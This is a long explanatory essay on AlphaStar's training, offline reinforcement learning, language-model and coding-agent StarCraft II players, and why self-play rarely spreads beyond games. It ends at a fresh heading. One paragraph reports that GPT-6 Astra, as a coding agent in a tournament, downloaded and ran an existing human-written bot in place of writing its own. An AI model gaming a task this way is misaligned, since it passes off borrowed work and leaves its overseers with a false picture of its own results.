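AlphaStar's final agents were rated 1,390 Elo points above the best offline agent, which means the offline agent would win about one game in 3,000 against them. That figure is very approximate because the final agents lost too few games for a precise rating. Mathieu and colleagues point out that AlphaStar also used several orders of magnitude more computing power. Its learners processed roughly 200 times as many steps, and it needed further hardware to play the games. But more computing power might not have helped the offline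 agents much, because the imitation agent stopped improving after about ten billion observations, or roughly three passes through the data.

### Why one improvement works better than many

Reinforcement learning normally alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and changing the policy to do better. Mathieu and colleagues had success only when they estimated the value of human play once and improved the policy against that fixed estimate. The worker attack illustrates what can go wrong with further rounds:

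1. The program estimates how often humans win from each position. The replays answer this directly, because they show how those humans continued and who won. The worker attack looks too good, but people rarely use it, so it hardly affects the estimates for earlier positions.
2. The program improves the policy, which now attacks with workers more often than humans do.
3. The program estimates how often the new policy would win. No replay shows this policy playing, so the program has to rely on the few moments when humans happened to act as it would. Because the new policy will often use the overrated attack, every position that leads to it now looks better too.
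4. The program improves the policy again. The agent now steers toward those positions, where it has even less data and larger errors to exploit.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, express this by treating the errors as false rewards. If Q(s, a) is the true value of action a in situation s, the estimate is

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + E(s, a)

where E adds up the estimation errors that the policy will meet later, just as Q adds up the rewards. Each round of improvement increases the sum of the two, and can do so by finding larger errors instead of better play.

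The experiments used simulated robots. With recordings from a moderately good controller, improving the policy once scored 83 on a hopping task, while repeatedly re-estimating and improving it scored 54. With recordings of random movement, the repeated method sometimes did better, scoring 16 against 7 on a running task. Random movement covers more of the possible actions, so the estimates have smaller errors, and there is more to gain from departing from the recorded behaviour. StarCraft replays are more like the first case, since people play competently and leave most actions untried.

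Mathieu and colleagues saw the same pattern in StarCraft II. When they updated the critic along with the policy, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the recorded actions. The win rate stayed high when they kept the critic fixed. Stopping training early could have preserved the gains from updating the critic, but the developers would have had to run games to find out when to stop. Search also improved play the first time, but an agent trained to copy the search's choices played worse when it searched again.

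Methods that estimate a separate value for every action performed worst. Deep Q-learning, the best known of them, never beat the Very Hard bot. Four methods that were more cautious won 83% to 84% of games, no more than plain imitation under the same conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends imitation as the first baseline for any offline study. If a more complicated method can't beat imitation, the data may not contain enough information to improve on it.

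The result of a game is also a weak guide to good play when the recorded games come from players of different skill levels. Matchmaking pairs people of similar strength, so weak players win games too, even though they would lose to the loser of a professional game. An agent that learns only from wins and losses would still credit the weak winners' actions.

### More games or better games?

Mathieu and colleagues trained imitation agents on different selections of the replays and tested them against the Very Hard bot:

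| Training data | Trajectories | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players above 6,000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players above 3,500, then wins by players above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the strongest players' games made the agent worse, because it had too few examples to cope with unfamiliar situations. Those games did help once the agent had learned from everyone else. A tenth of the trajectories, about 280,000 spread over three races and ten maps, gave nearly the same win rate as the full set, but smaller samples did much worse. SCC needed far fewer replays to train a competent imitator because it learned only one match-up on one map.

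DI-star's developers also found that predicting human actions more accurately didn't guarantee stronger play. An imitation agent with an LSTM, the kind of memory AlphaStar used, predicted them better than an agent without memory but won only 70% of games, compared with the other agent's 84%. Developers therefore still need to run test games to choose between agents. Offline training saves most of the computing because agents learn without playing the game, but a team without a simulator would have no safe way to find out which agent is stronger.

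### Results since 2023

*AlphaStar Unplugged* still appears to be the largest offline experiment on full StarCraft II games. More recent projects use recordings on a smaller scale. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) trains a small language model on about 110,000 examples from human games. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) uses 100 games between a scripted agent and the built-in AI to train a model that predicts how a game will develop.

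Research on other tasks gives little reason to expect that more recordings alone would close the gap. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that many standard offline methods barely improved on long tasks, even with datasets orders of magnitude larger. They improved when the researchers shortened the span over which the methods had to link actions to later results. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from short segments can make a good policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data. In StarCraft II, a two-minute segment may show the resources spent on a second base but not the larger army that the base's income later funds.

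*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (2022) proves that, in a game with an opponent, recordings of the best strategies playing each other aren't enough to learn those strategies. The data must also cover games in which either player switches to another strategy while the other keeps theirs. Human replays include only the alternatives that people try, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters kept producing new ones.

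Developers with large replay collections still train their agents on new games. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained agents for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee on about 840,000 human replays. They budgeted only $100 and $200 for the main imitation runs of their two networks, not counting the search for good settings. After further supervised training, the smaller network won 69.7% of 152 test games. After reinforcement learning, mostly through self-play, it won 98.4% of 244 games. The two tests used different sets of opponents, so the difference in win rates doesn't measure how much the new games helped. In the second test, the opponents also had a built-in reaction delay of at least a third of a second, while Faynt had none.

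### Where the recordings come from

Blizzard's replays are a by-product of a popular game. Millions of people played because they enjoyed it, and the matchmaking system rated them and found them opponents of similar strength. The game recorded every command and result exactly, at almost no extra cost. Blizzard then removed the players' identities and published the files. *SC2Tools* (2025), a paper on software for processing replays, cites two public collections of tournament games, SC2ReSet and SC2EGSet.

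Even other online games don't always keep such complete records. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) uses 475,000 human battles from a website that saves only what a spectator could see. The files don't list the players' teams, though each player knew their own, so the researchers had to reconstruct both players' views, filling the gaps with statistics on how people usually build teams.

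Most tasks outside games have no archive of recordings like Blizzard's, and paying people to produce one could cost more than the self-play it was meant to replace. Each of the 1.4 million games in DeepMind's dataset took two players about eleven minutes, which adds up to roughly 510,000 hours of their time. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $10 million, three times the public price of the TPUs for AlphaStar's final run.

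## Can language models play StarCraft II without this training?

General language models learn some StarCraft II strategy during training from guides and forum posts written by players. Developers can use that knowledge in place of most replays and self-play. They can have a language model choose commands during the game, or have a coding agent write a bot that then plays by itself. By late 2026, language models choosing commands had beaten the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Bots written by coding agents had beaten the strongest one that cheats, but neither result is evidence of professional-level play.

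### Playing through a text interface

*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextStarCraft II, which turns the game into text. The language model reads a report on its resources, units, buildings, work in progress and research, and the enemies it can see. It replies with commands such as "build a Photon Cannon" or "attack". An agent that uses the same commands lists 72 of them, including one for doing nothing.

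Scripts carry out the model's commands by choosing where buildings go and which enemies the units target, so the model never controls an individual unit. Like TStarBot1's macro-actions, the scripts remove most of the actions that AlphaStar had to choose from at each step.

Language models are also too slow to respond at every moment, so Ma, Mi and colleagues collect several observations, shorten each with simple rules and send them to the model together. The model describes the situation, predicts the opponent's plan and proposes several commands, which the game carries out one by one from a queue. Five minutes into one game, the observations showed that the Zerg opponent had a Roach Warren. The model predicted that an early Roach attack might come and ordered a Photon Cannon and a Shield Battery for defence.

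In the main test, each model played 20 games as Protoss against the built-in Zerg AI at level 5 of 10. GPT-4 Turbo won twelve, GPT-3.5 eleven and Claude 2.1 three. The results depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-3.5 won no games at level 5 with a simple prompt, but won half with one that led it through an analysis like an experienced player's. With that second prompt, it won only 8% at level 6. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) describes another GPT-3.5 agent, with more expert knowledge in its prompt, that won 75% of its games at level 6 and some at level 7. People still supplied knowledge of the game, but as written advice instead of replays.

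Ma, Mi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen 1.8B, on records of GPT-3.5's games. It then played ten real-time games against each of four people. It won all ten games against a beginner and five against a Gold player, but lost every game to both a Grandmaster and a professional.

Ma, Mi and colleagues argue that their agent nevertheless makes more rational strategic choices than AlphaStar, which in one game failed to prepare for an attack by Oracles, a Protoss air unit. They compare selected moments from different games against different opponents. This comparison supports the earlier criticism that AlphaStar adapts poorly, but it doesn't show that the language model adapts well enough to beat strong players.

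### Predicting what a command will do

A language model may correctly describe Supply Depots as necessary for a larger army and still build one at the wrong time. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* addresses this with StarWM, a model trained to predict what the player will observe five seconds after giving a command. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 examples from the 100 scripted games mentioned earlier.

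The agent first proposes an action, then StarWM predicts the result, and the agent reconsiders. In one example, it proposed a Supply Depot. StarWM predicted that building it would leave only 50 minerals, while the player would still have room for 18 more supply. The agent trained a worker instead.

This agent relies much less on scripts than TextStarCraft II does. The language model names a unit, an action and a target, for example ordering one Hellion to move to a specific point. With Qwen3-32B choosing the actions, the agent played 20 Terran-against-Terran games at each of levels 5, 6 and 7 on a small map, Flat64. Adding StarWM raised its wins from 13 to 28 out of 60, a gain too large to attribute to chance.

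Part of the benefit came from having the agent reconsider its choice. In a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B at level 7, the agent spent 59% of the game unable to produce units because it lacked supply. Asking it to review its choice, without any prediction, cut this to 9%, and StarWM cut it to about 6%. Wins rose from none in 20 games to one with the review and four with StarWM, too few to measure how much the review and the predictions each contributed.

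StarWM predicts the player's own economy well but not the opponent's movements. Its predictions of the positions of enemy units and buildings were slightly worse than assuming that nothing would change. Better prediction would need more memory of what the player had scouted, a problem that ROA-Star addresses with a separate prediction network.

### Reusing moves from earlier games

EpicStar, the agent in Wu and Hu (2026), *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, uses a store of past games. In the experiments, the store held 4,592 moments from five games won by a scripted bot, although Wu and Hu present it as a way for agents to learn from their own experience.

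During a game, EpicStar looks up moments in stored games with the same time on the clock and ranks them by how closely their units and resources match its own. If the best match contains an action, EpicStar repeats it. Otherwise, it can use a command from a queue that the language model fills at intervals. The model's prompt describes the strategy in the stored games so that its suggestions fit the copied actions.

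With GPT-4o mini, EpicStar won 27 of 40 games at level 5 and 12 of 40 at level 6. When Wu and Hu removed the model's new suggestions, leaving the agent to rely on the stored games, it won 24 at level 5 and 7 at level 6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the scripted bot's moves may account for most of the agent's strength.

EpicStar's clearest gain was in cost. It used about 75,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per game, compared with about 518,000 for the original TextStarCraft II method. It also played on two maps that were not in its stored games, and the build orders it had copied from the scripted bot worked there too.

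### Playing without pausing the game

StarWM's developers paused the game whenever the agent was thinking, which a human opponent would not do in a normal match. With the 8-billion-weight model, each decision took 11.6 seconds on average, or 2.0 seconds without prediction and review.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2026) avoids the pauses by giving two models different jobs. JEV, a fast commercial model that selects from a list of options, chooses a command at most once a second. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's much slower general model, updates the overall plan about once a minute. Game code places buildings, assigns workers and carries out army orders.

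JEV alone couldn't beat even level 2 within 20 minutes, and it never built a second base. The interface showed only commands that the player could afford, and a new base costs 400 minerals. JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals, so the option to build a base never appeared. In the combined system, GPT-6 can reserve minerals for a base, and the code hides less important purchases until the player has enough. The combined system also makes the army keep attacking for a minimum time, which stops JEV from ordering an attack and then a retreat two seconds later.

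The combined system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, and lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map. Four wins are encouraging but too few to establish a reliable win rate. An agent with an even chance of winning each game would win four in a row about 6% of the time. Ma, Zhao and colleagues also improved the interface when they added GPT-6, so the planning wasn't the only change.

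In separate battles without an economy, where JEV had to command every unit, the combined system won only 7 of 105 fights. Units often kept attacking when they should have backed away while their weapons recharged. The scripts that command units for a language model are therefore important to its success in full games.

The table gives the main results for agents that use a language model during play. Level 7 is the Elite bot, which some papers call "VeryHard".

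| Agent and model | Wins by opponent level | Match-up and maps | Work done by scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II, GPT-4 Turbo | Level 5: 12 of 20 | Protoss against Zerg; Altitude, Ancient Cistern | Building placement, targeting and unit control |
| StarWM, Qwen3-32B | Level 5: 10 of 20; level 6: 8 of 20; level 7: 10 of 20 | Terran against Terran; Flat64 | Little beyond translating orders; the game pauses |
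| EpicStar, GPT-4o mini | Level 5: 27 of 40; level 6: 12 of 40 | Protoss against Zerg; Abyssal Reef, Ever Dream | As in TextStarCraft II, with fewer fixed attack and defence routines |
| JEV-Star, JEV and GPT-6 Astra | Level 5: 1 of 1; level 6: 1 of 1; level 7: 2 of 2; level 8: 0 of 1 | Protoss against Zerg; Altitude | Building placement, workers, army orders and spending rules |

Some game-specific training still helps. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights raised its win rate at level 6 from 55% to 71%, and that the fine-tuned model won 73% of its games at level 7. It also criticizes TextStarCraft II for making the game easier by leaving low-level actions to scripts. *LLM-PySC2* (2025), which introduces another interface, found that models without task-specific instructions invented facts and coordinated their units poorly.

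### Having a coding agent write the bot

A language model can also write a program before the match to play the game. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave coding agents a description of StarCraft II, its low-level programming interface and an empty file, with no starter code or ready-made bot framework. Each agent wrote a Python program, ran it in the game and revised it based on the results, deciding for itself when to stop. The finished program then played 16 games without a language model, on maps and starting conditions the agent hadn't encountered.

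The process resembles ordinary programming more than reinforcement learning. In one session, a bot won only just before the time limit. The coding agent replayed the match with extra measurements and found that the army was wandering because the bot had no record of any enemy buildings to attack. The agent added a routine that sent squads to search the whole map. The next version won the same scenario in a third of the time, and the final program won 14 of its 16 test games. AlphaStar would have needed many games to learn a comparable behavior.

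Newer models wrote much stronger programs. Against the level 7 (Elite) bot, programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 won no games, while those by its successor, Claude Fable 5, won 59% on average. Programs from GPT-6 Astra's three sessions won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 games. Against the level 10 bot, which cheats, Fable 5's programs won no games, while Astra's won 16, 5 and 12.

With the same model and opponent, one session could produce a bot with a perfect score and another a bot that usually lost. The coding agents also didn't always keep their best program. After about twelve minutes, one Astra session had a program that could win all 16 test games, but it finished with one that won 12.

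The programs' results depended heavily on which opponent they had practised against. Astra's best bot developed against level 10 won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, but its bots developed against Elite won at most one of six games against level 10. A coding agent that works against one fixed opponent has no exploiter to reveal other weaknesses, so a high score may reflect a strategy that suits that opponent's habits.

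A coding agent may also use an existing bot instead of writing one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra downloaded and ran Stardust, a leading human-written bot, in October 2026 during the StarSkirmish tournament for Brood War, the original game's expansion.

### How strong are they beside AlphaStar?

AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster against people. The 2026 agents described here have results only against the built-in AI, so how they would rank against people is unknown. DeepMind placed the Elite bot at about Gold level, and Wu and Hu roughly equate level 10 with low Platinum. Beating these bots is a useful test of competence, but they are several leagues below professional players.

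Wins against the built-in AI can mislead. TStarBot1 won 81% of its games against level 10 but lost games to Platinum and Diamond players. Astra's programs won 33 of 48 games (69%) against the same level, though the best of them may be stronger. Nobody has shown that they can handle a human who recognizes their strategy and changes plans. AlphaStar's imitation agents, an early stage of its training, beat level 7 (Elite) nearly every time, so even a perfect record at that level wouldn't show that the new agents are stronger.

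JEV's median response time is 0.42 seconds, close to that of AlphaStar, which usually needed almost half a second to respond to a surprise. But JEV makes at most one decision per second, whereas AlphaStar could take 22 actions in five seconds. GPT-6 takes a median of 28 seconds to produce a plan, so if the opponent suddenly changes strategy, it may need to respond before the new plan arrives. A program written in advance doesn't have this delay, because it doesn't call a model during the match.

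### What a game costs

JEV-Star's model charges averaged $3.71 per game, and GPT-6 accounted for 96% of that. AlphaStar ran on one consumer GPU, so a ten-minute game would cost about 17 cents at $1 per GPU-hour. A bot written by a coding agent should cost less to run, since it needs neither a large neural network nor a language model.

JEV-Star costs more per game to run, but it is still cheaper overall for someone who wants only a few games. At $3.54 more per game, it could play roughly 900,000 games before the extra running costs reached $3.2 million, the public price of the TPUs for AlphaStar's final run. At the estimated 2026 rental price of $330,000 for the same TPUs, it could play about 93,000. These calculations leave out AlphaStar's CPUs and the cost of developing either system. AlphaStar is also a far stronger player.

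The same price, $3.71 per match, makes it impractical to improve such an agent by having it play as many matches as AlphaStar did. One AlphaStar agent played nearly 60 million matches in training, and playing that many with a language model would cost more than $220 million. A team would first have to replace the large model with something cheaper, as the coding agents do by writing a program.

### Moving to another map or game

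Language-model agents have an advantage when the task changes, but they can lose much of it if their control scripts only work for the original task. StarWM could not use the complete TextStarCraft II system for comparison in Terran-against-Terran games, because that system's hand-written control scripts were tied to Protoss against Zerg. It rebuilt only the system's method of summarizing observations. The language model could discuss Terran strategy without retraining, but someone would have had to write new code to carry it out.

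Coding agents can write that code themselves. Huang and Xiao tested the StarCraft II bots on unfamiliar maps and used the same basic procedure for a privately written dungeon game and an open-source version of Civilization. GPT-6 Astra's programs cleared 97.9% of the dungeon game's test levels, although the model's pretraining couldn't have included a guide to this unpublished game. In Civilization, the model's three programs won all 48 test games in the hardest setting tested.

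Each new game required a new session and a new program. For the dungeon game, a session cost about $15 with Astra and $73 with Fable 5. StarCraft II and Civilization games take much longer to run, so those prices may not apply to them. One coding agent using an older GPT model worked on Civilization for about 190 hours and produced a program that won none of its 16 test games.

Applying AlphaStar's method to a game as different as Civilization would require a new network design, a suitable collection of human games and another long training run. The coding agents reduced the amount of game-specific training, but they still needed an interface, a simulator to run many test games and a clear measure of winning.

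### The training that someone else paid for

GPT-6 Astra's users don't pay separately for its pretraining, but the provider has to recover that cost through its prices. Counting pretraining changes the comparison with AlphaStar greatly. Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4 is about 190 times AlphaStar's total number of operations, and the multiple for Grok 4 is about 4,500. GPT-4 Turbo, which came after GPT-4, won only 12 of 20 games at level 5.

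Language models also write software, answer questions and do many other jobs, so it would be unfair to attribute all of their pretraining to StarCraft II. It would also be unfair to ignore pretraining while counting every step of AlphaStar's self-play. A team that needs one new agent only has to pay for what it adds to an existing model, which makes language models much cheaper for that team than AlphaStar's method. An estimate of all the computing behind each agent should include pretraining, and by that measure AlphaStar used less.

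## Why has the method not spread to most other decision tasks?

Reusing AlphaStar could mean giving a trained agent a new task or training a new agent with the same method. The trained agents are narrow even within StarCraft II. The method is more general, but it requires a task that a computer can simulate quickly and accurately, and score without dispute. Many tasks outside games don't meet those conditions, however cheap computing becomes.

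### How narrow the trained agents are

AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race, and maps were another limit. A few weeks before the test on Battle.net, Blizzard changed the set of maps in use. Instead of retraining the agents, Vinyals and colleagues had them play only on the four of the seven available maps that were also in the old set. Human players could also exclude up to three maps, so this wasn't an unfair advantage, but the test didn't show how well the agents would have played on a map they had never seen.

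Rule changes can affect an agent as much as a new map. Blizzard regularly adjusts the price or strength of units, and an agent's weights reflect the old values. DI-star's developers trained their agents on game versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.3. According to the project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *DI-star*, some changes in the March 2022 patch had a "huge impact on performance", so the developers test the agents only on the older version 4.10.0. They don't report how much worse the agents became. Smaller changes may do less harm, since AlphaStar learned from human games on versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 and played its rated games on 4.9.3.

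ROA-Star is even narrower, since it plays only one match-up on one map. It would need new replays, a new imitation network and probably another training run of several weeks to play Terran. By contrast, Dario Wünsch switched from Zerg to Protoss for his December 2018 match after about a hundred practice games.

None of these teams promised an agent that could move to another task. DeepMind's claim is about the method, as is that of Huang and colleagues, who recommend ROA-Star's two main ideas for other large games: exploiters with assigned strategies and a network that predicts the opponent's plans.

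### Which parts of the method carry over

In the AlphaStar paper's section on generality, Vinyals and colleagues discuss the program's components one by one. The table gives the condition they attach to each.

| Component | What another task must have |
|---|---|
| Network design | Observations that consist of images, lists and sets |
| Choosing an action part by part | Commands with defined slots, such as "move" plus a unit and a place |
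| Imitation | A large number of human demonstrations |
| Strategy statistic z | Someone who knows what distinguishes one plan from another, and a way to measure the difference |
| Reinforcement learning, including UPGO | Any environment in which reinforcement learning is possible |
| League | More than one player |

Vinyals and colleagues present only the conditions for imitation and z as real restrictions, but the condition for reinforcement learning is harder to meet than it looks. AlphaStar's environment was a program that reported the winner at the end of every match, and DeepMind could run 16,000 copies of it for each agent. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* that reinforcement learning is fairly easy to apply to a new domain if someone has already defined the environment, the actions and the reward,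 and that video games come with all three.

Vinyals and colleagues also name personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots as tasks that resemble StarCraft II. All of them are hard because they require quick decisions among many possible actions with incomplete information. But a personal assistant is harder to train than a StarCraft II agent because its task has no built-in simulator and no clear win or loss.

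### The cost argument

The argument that AlphaStar's requirements keep the method from other tasks has five premises:

1. The method needs many human demonstrations.
2. It needs a fast and exact simulator.
3. It needs a clear measure of success.
4. It needs a large amount of computing.
5. Most decision tasks lack at least one of these.

The first premise, that training needs human demonstrations, holds for StarCraft II but not for every task. The Generals.io agent described earlier beat the best humans without training on any human games. Demonstrations are essential when an agent that acts at random almost never does anything useful.

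The need for a simulator is much harder to avoid. Each AlphaStar agent played the equivalent of an estimated 1,100 years of StarCraft II. If that training had to take place in the real world, a thousand machines running day and night would need more than a year to train one agent.

The simulator also has to be accurate, because training strengthens whatever wins in the simulation. If the simulation makes a risky manoeuvre succeed too often, the agent will learn to rely on it, much as an offline agent relies on the overrated worker attack. AlphaStar didn't have this problem because its simulator was the game it would later play. Any task with a physical or human component has to use an approximation.

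The third premise is also hard to meet. There is always some number a program can be trained to maximize, but it may be the wrong one. For example, DeepMind's first StarCraft II agents didn't learn to win when they were trained to maximize Blizzard's running score.

Computing is different because the amount depends on the task:

total cost = number of steps × cost per step

Training an agent takes many steps when the game is long and has 10²⁶ possible actions, and a slow simulator makes each step take longer. Simple tasks need fewer steps, and each step runs faster. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of 37 small decision tasks, reports that training an agent from scratch took two million steps and about four GPU-hours per task. An AlphaStar agent generated almost 50,000 times as many new steps.

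The fifth premise is the hardest to test, since nobody has an agreed list of decision tasks to count. Individual cases are more informative.

### Four tasks that are not video games

Suppose a hospital wants a program to decide which patients with a serious infection should receive a certain drug. Its thousands of records of doctors' decisions could serve as demonstrations, but they may omit some of the reasons for those decisions.

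For example, the drug might raise survival from 50% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild cases. As a result, 67% of the treated patients survive, compared with 82% of the untreated ones. The drug helps both groups, but it appears harmful because the sickest patients receive it most often. A program can correct for this only if the records describe how ill each patient was, and they may not if the doctor judged that from the patient's appearance and wrote nothing down.

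A hospital comparing a drug with another option cannot try both on millions of patients, as an AlphaStar agent could try two strategies in millions of matches. Simulated patients would help only if they responded to the drug as real patients do, which is part of what the hospital is trying to find out. Patients may also disagree about how much extra survival justifies severe side effects, so the measure of success is open to dispute. Computing would probably be one of the smaller expenses. AlphaStar's league of training opponents would add little, because an infection does not plan counter-strategies.

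A robot that puts cups on a shelf is a better candidate for the method. People can demonstrate the task by steering the robot, and a camera can check whether the cup is on the shelf. Researchers also commonly train simulated robots in physics simulators such as MuJoCo. But small errors in the simulated friction or weight can make a grip that works in the simulation fail on a real cup. Training on the real robot avoids those errors, but it is slow and breaks cups. Success is also harder to define for a broader task, such as tidying a kitchen.

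**A military wargame.** A wargame is the closest of the four to StarCraft II. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) wrote *AI and Wargaming* for a research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence. They looked at existing computer wargames such as *Command: Modern Air and Naval Operations*, in which a player may command hundreds of units and make around 100,000 decisions in one game. They judged StarCraft II and Dota 2 to be more similar to wargames than chess, Go, Atari games or simulated robots are.

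A large exercise with up to hundreds of participants takes place mostly without a computer, so no agent could practise on it. Smaller wargames for comparing pieces of equipment suit the method better because they repeat tightly controlled scenarios. Even so, Goodman and colleagues found that no existing software framework adequately supported wargame AI, and they recommended building one. They also stressed the value of a fast simulator that a program can copy mid-game, which would allow planning methods that search ahead and need no training.

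Cost matters more in wargaming than in the hospital. Goodman and colleagues estimate that one training run of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, cost more than $250,000, and that the StarCraft II results cost several million dollars including staff. They considered it vital to avoid spending that much on each wargame. One remedy is to let the agent choose among scripts such as "take cover" or "patrol with active sonar". They say this can speed up learning by orders of magnitude but reduces flexibility. How informative a victory in the simulation is would still depend on how accurately the simulation models real weapons and people.

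Fixing bugs in software that has good automatic tests meets the method's requirements. A language model can run the repaired program on an ordinary computer, which behaves as it will in actual use apart from differences in setup, so it serves as an accurate simulator. The tests measure success. The model has already learned from a great deal of human-written code, which provides the demonstrations. The remaining requirement is computing power, and AI companies have plenty of it.

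The hospital task lacks an accurate simulator and an agreed measure of success, and the robot task has only an approximate simulator. The wargame has a rough simulator and a rough measure of success, but would need expensive new software and training. The software task has none of these problems, and reinforcement learning has spread fastest in tasks like it.

### Would cheaper computing be enough?

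Computing keeps getting cheaper, which is an objection to the cost argument. On the trend described earlier, the TPU time for AlphaStar's final run would cost about $330,000 in 2026 instead of $3.2 million. Epoch AI similarly argues that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Falling costs weaken the fourth premise but not the second or third.

Ataraxos, the Stratego agent mentioned earlier, shows how better methods weaken the fourth premise further. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and learns what an opposing piece is only when two pieces fight. Before Ataraxos, DeepMind (2022) had trained DeepNash, which reached the all-time top three on a large online platform, but the best humans remained stronger.

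*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 games between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. The games took place over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos didn't adapt. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the world championship in August 2025.

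The table compares the main self-play run with that of one AlphaStar agent.

| | AlphaStar, each agent | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 devices, 4,200 CPU cores | 16 H100 GPUs |
| Training time | 44 days | 7 days |
| New steps | About 95 billion (estimated) | 208 billion |
| Games | Nearly 60 million (estimated) | 163 million |
| Cost | About $270,000 at 2019 prices, without CPUs | A few thousand dollars |

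Ataraxos needed about twice as many steps as an AlphaStar agent, but each step was far cheaper. If the total was $5,000, a million steps cost about two cents, compared with almost three dollars for AlphaStar. Newer chips explain perhaps a factor of seven of that difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the simulator, which Sokota and colleagues wrote to run on the GPU, aiming for about ten million moves per second. At that speed, simulating every move in the run would take less than six hours, leaving nearly all of the week for the networks.

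Ataraxos also learned more from each game than DeepNash did. It used about 1/30 as many games and cost about 1/500 as much to train. One reason is that it trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted, which cut the time per training round by a factor of about 2.5.

Ataraxos handles two of AlphaStar's problems differently. AlphaStar's KL penalty keeps the agent close to human play, whereas Ataraxos starts with a penalty for departing from random legal moves and gradually relaxes it. Random play probably works as a starting point in Stratego because random moves still lead to fights and sometimes captures, but random orders in StarCraft II hardly ever produce an army.

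Ataraxos also has no league. To avoid cycling through strategies, its training makes large changes to the policy early, while the penalty is strong, and smaller changes as the penalty weakens. Sokota and colleagues report that keeping the size of the changes in proportion to the penalty made progress stable. After training, a second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Ataraxos then searches ahead from many possible versions of the board, which StarCraft II agents don't do.

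The team used the same techniques for a shorter form of Stratego, the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game dou dizhu, and matched or exceeded the previous best results in all three. The method therefore transfers between games, although each required new training.

MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now* summarizes an October 2026 Ars Technica article suggesting that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions with hidden information. Sokota and colleagues are more specific about the limits, and consider practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Ataraxos is good evidence that self-play doesn't have to cost millions. It is also good evidence that the simulator matters more than the price of computing, since a week on 16 GPUs would have accomplished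 much less with a slow simulator.

### Leagues on a small budget

Other researchers have reused league training by leaving out most of what made AlphaStar's league expensive. *Learning Heterogeneous Agent Cooperation via Multiagent League Training* (Fu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) trains a team of two drones and eight ground vehicles to fight a scripted team in a simulator. Its league uses old versions of the agents as teammates, rather than as opponents as in AlphaStar's league. In 90% of games, one type of vehicle follows an old policy, and the others have to learn to work with it.

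This is useful when a team can't update all its machines at once. For example, if engineers improve the drones' software, the ground vehicles should still be able to cooperate with them. The trained team won 98% of its test games, compared with 88% to 92% for two versions of a standard method for cooperative tasks.

The whole experiment ran on a single GPU and used no human games or exploiters. The program trained one set of policies at a time instead of twelve agents and kept at most five old versions. When the pool was full, it deleted the newer of the two versions with the most similar win rates. *Prioritized League Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to larger teams and again trains only one set of policies, citing the expense of AlphaStar's league. It also gives more weight to games with the vehicle types whose old versions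 weaken the team most.

Several projects have used small leagues in card games. *Strategy Masking* (2025) keeps AlphaStar's division of roles for the bluffing game Coup. Both the main agent and its exploiters start from random weights, and each stage lasts only 50,000 games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a fixed-size pool of agents for poker, and a new agent replaces the lowest-rated member if the new agent's rating is higher. The developers add opponents with deliberate flaws, such as excessive aggression, so that the agent also learns to take advantage of weak players.

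A small league can make an agent look stronger than it is. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several ways of choosing training opponents for another card game. The agent that played fixed opponents in almost 60% of its late training games did best against four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models), but finished near the bottom in a playoff among the trained agents. Agents that practised mostly against copies of themselves had learned to beat players like themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that league training made agents more robust in the fighting game Street Fighter, but that a program trained against them could still learn to beat them.

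These projects show that groups other than large companies can use a league. But all of them take place in games or simulated battles with a clear winner, so they don't show that the method has moved beyond games. They mainly reuse the pool of old versions, and most omit the human demonstrations and the strategy statistic z. Many other tasks have no opponent, so cost isn't needed to explain why leagues are absent there.

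### Reinforcement learning on language models

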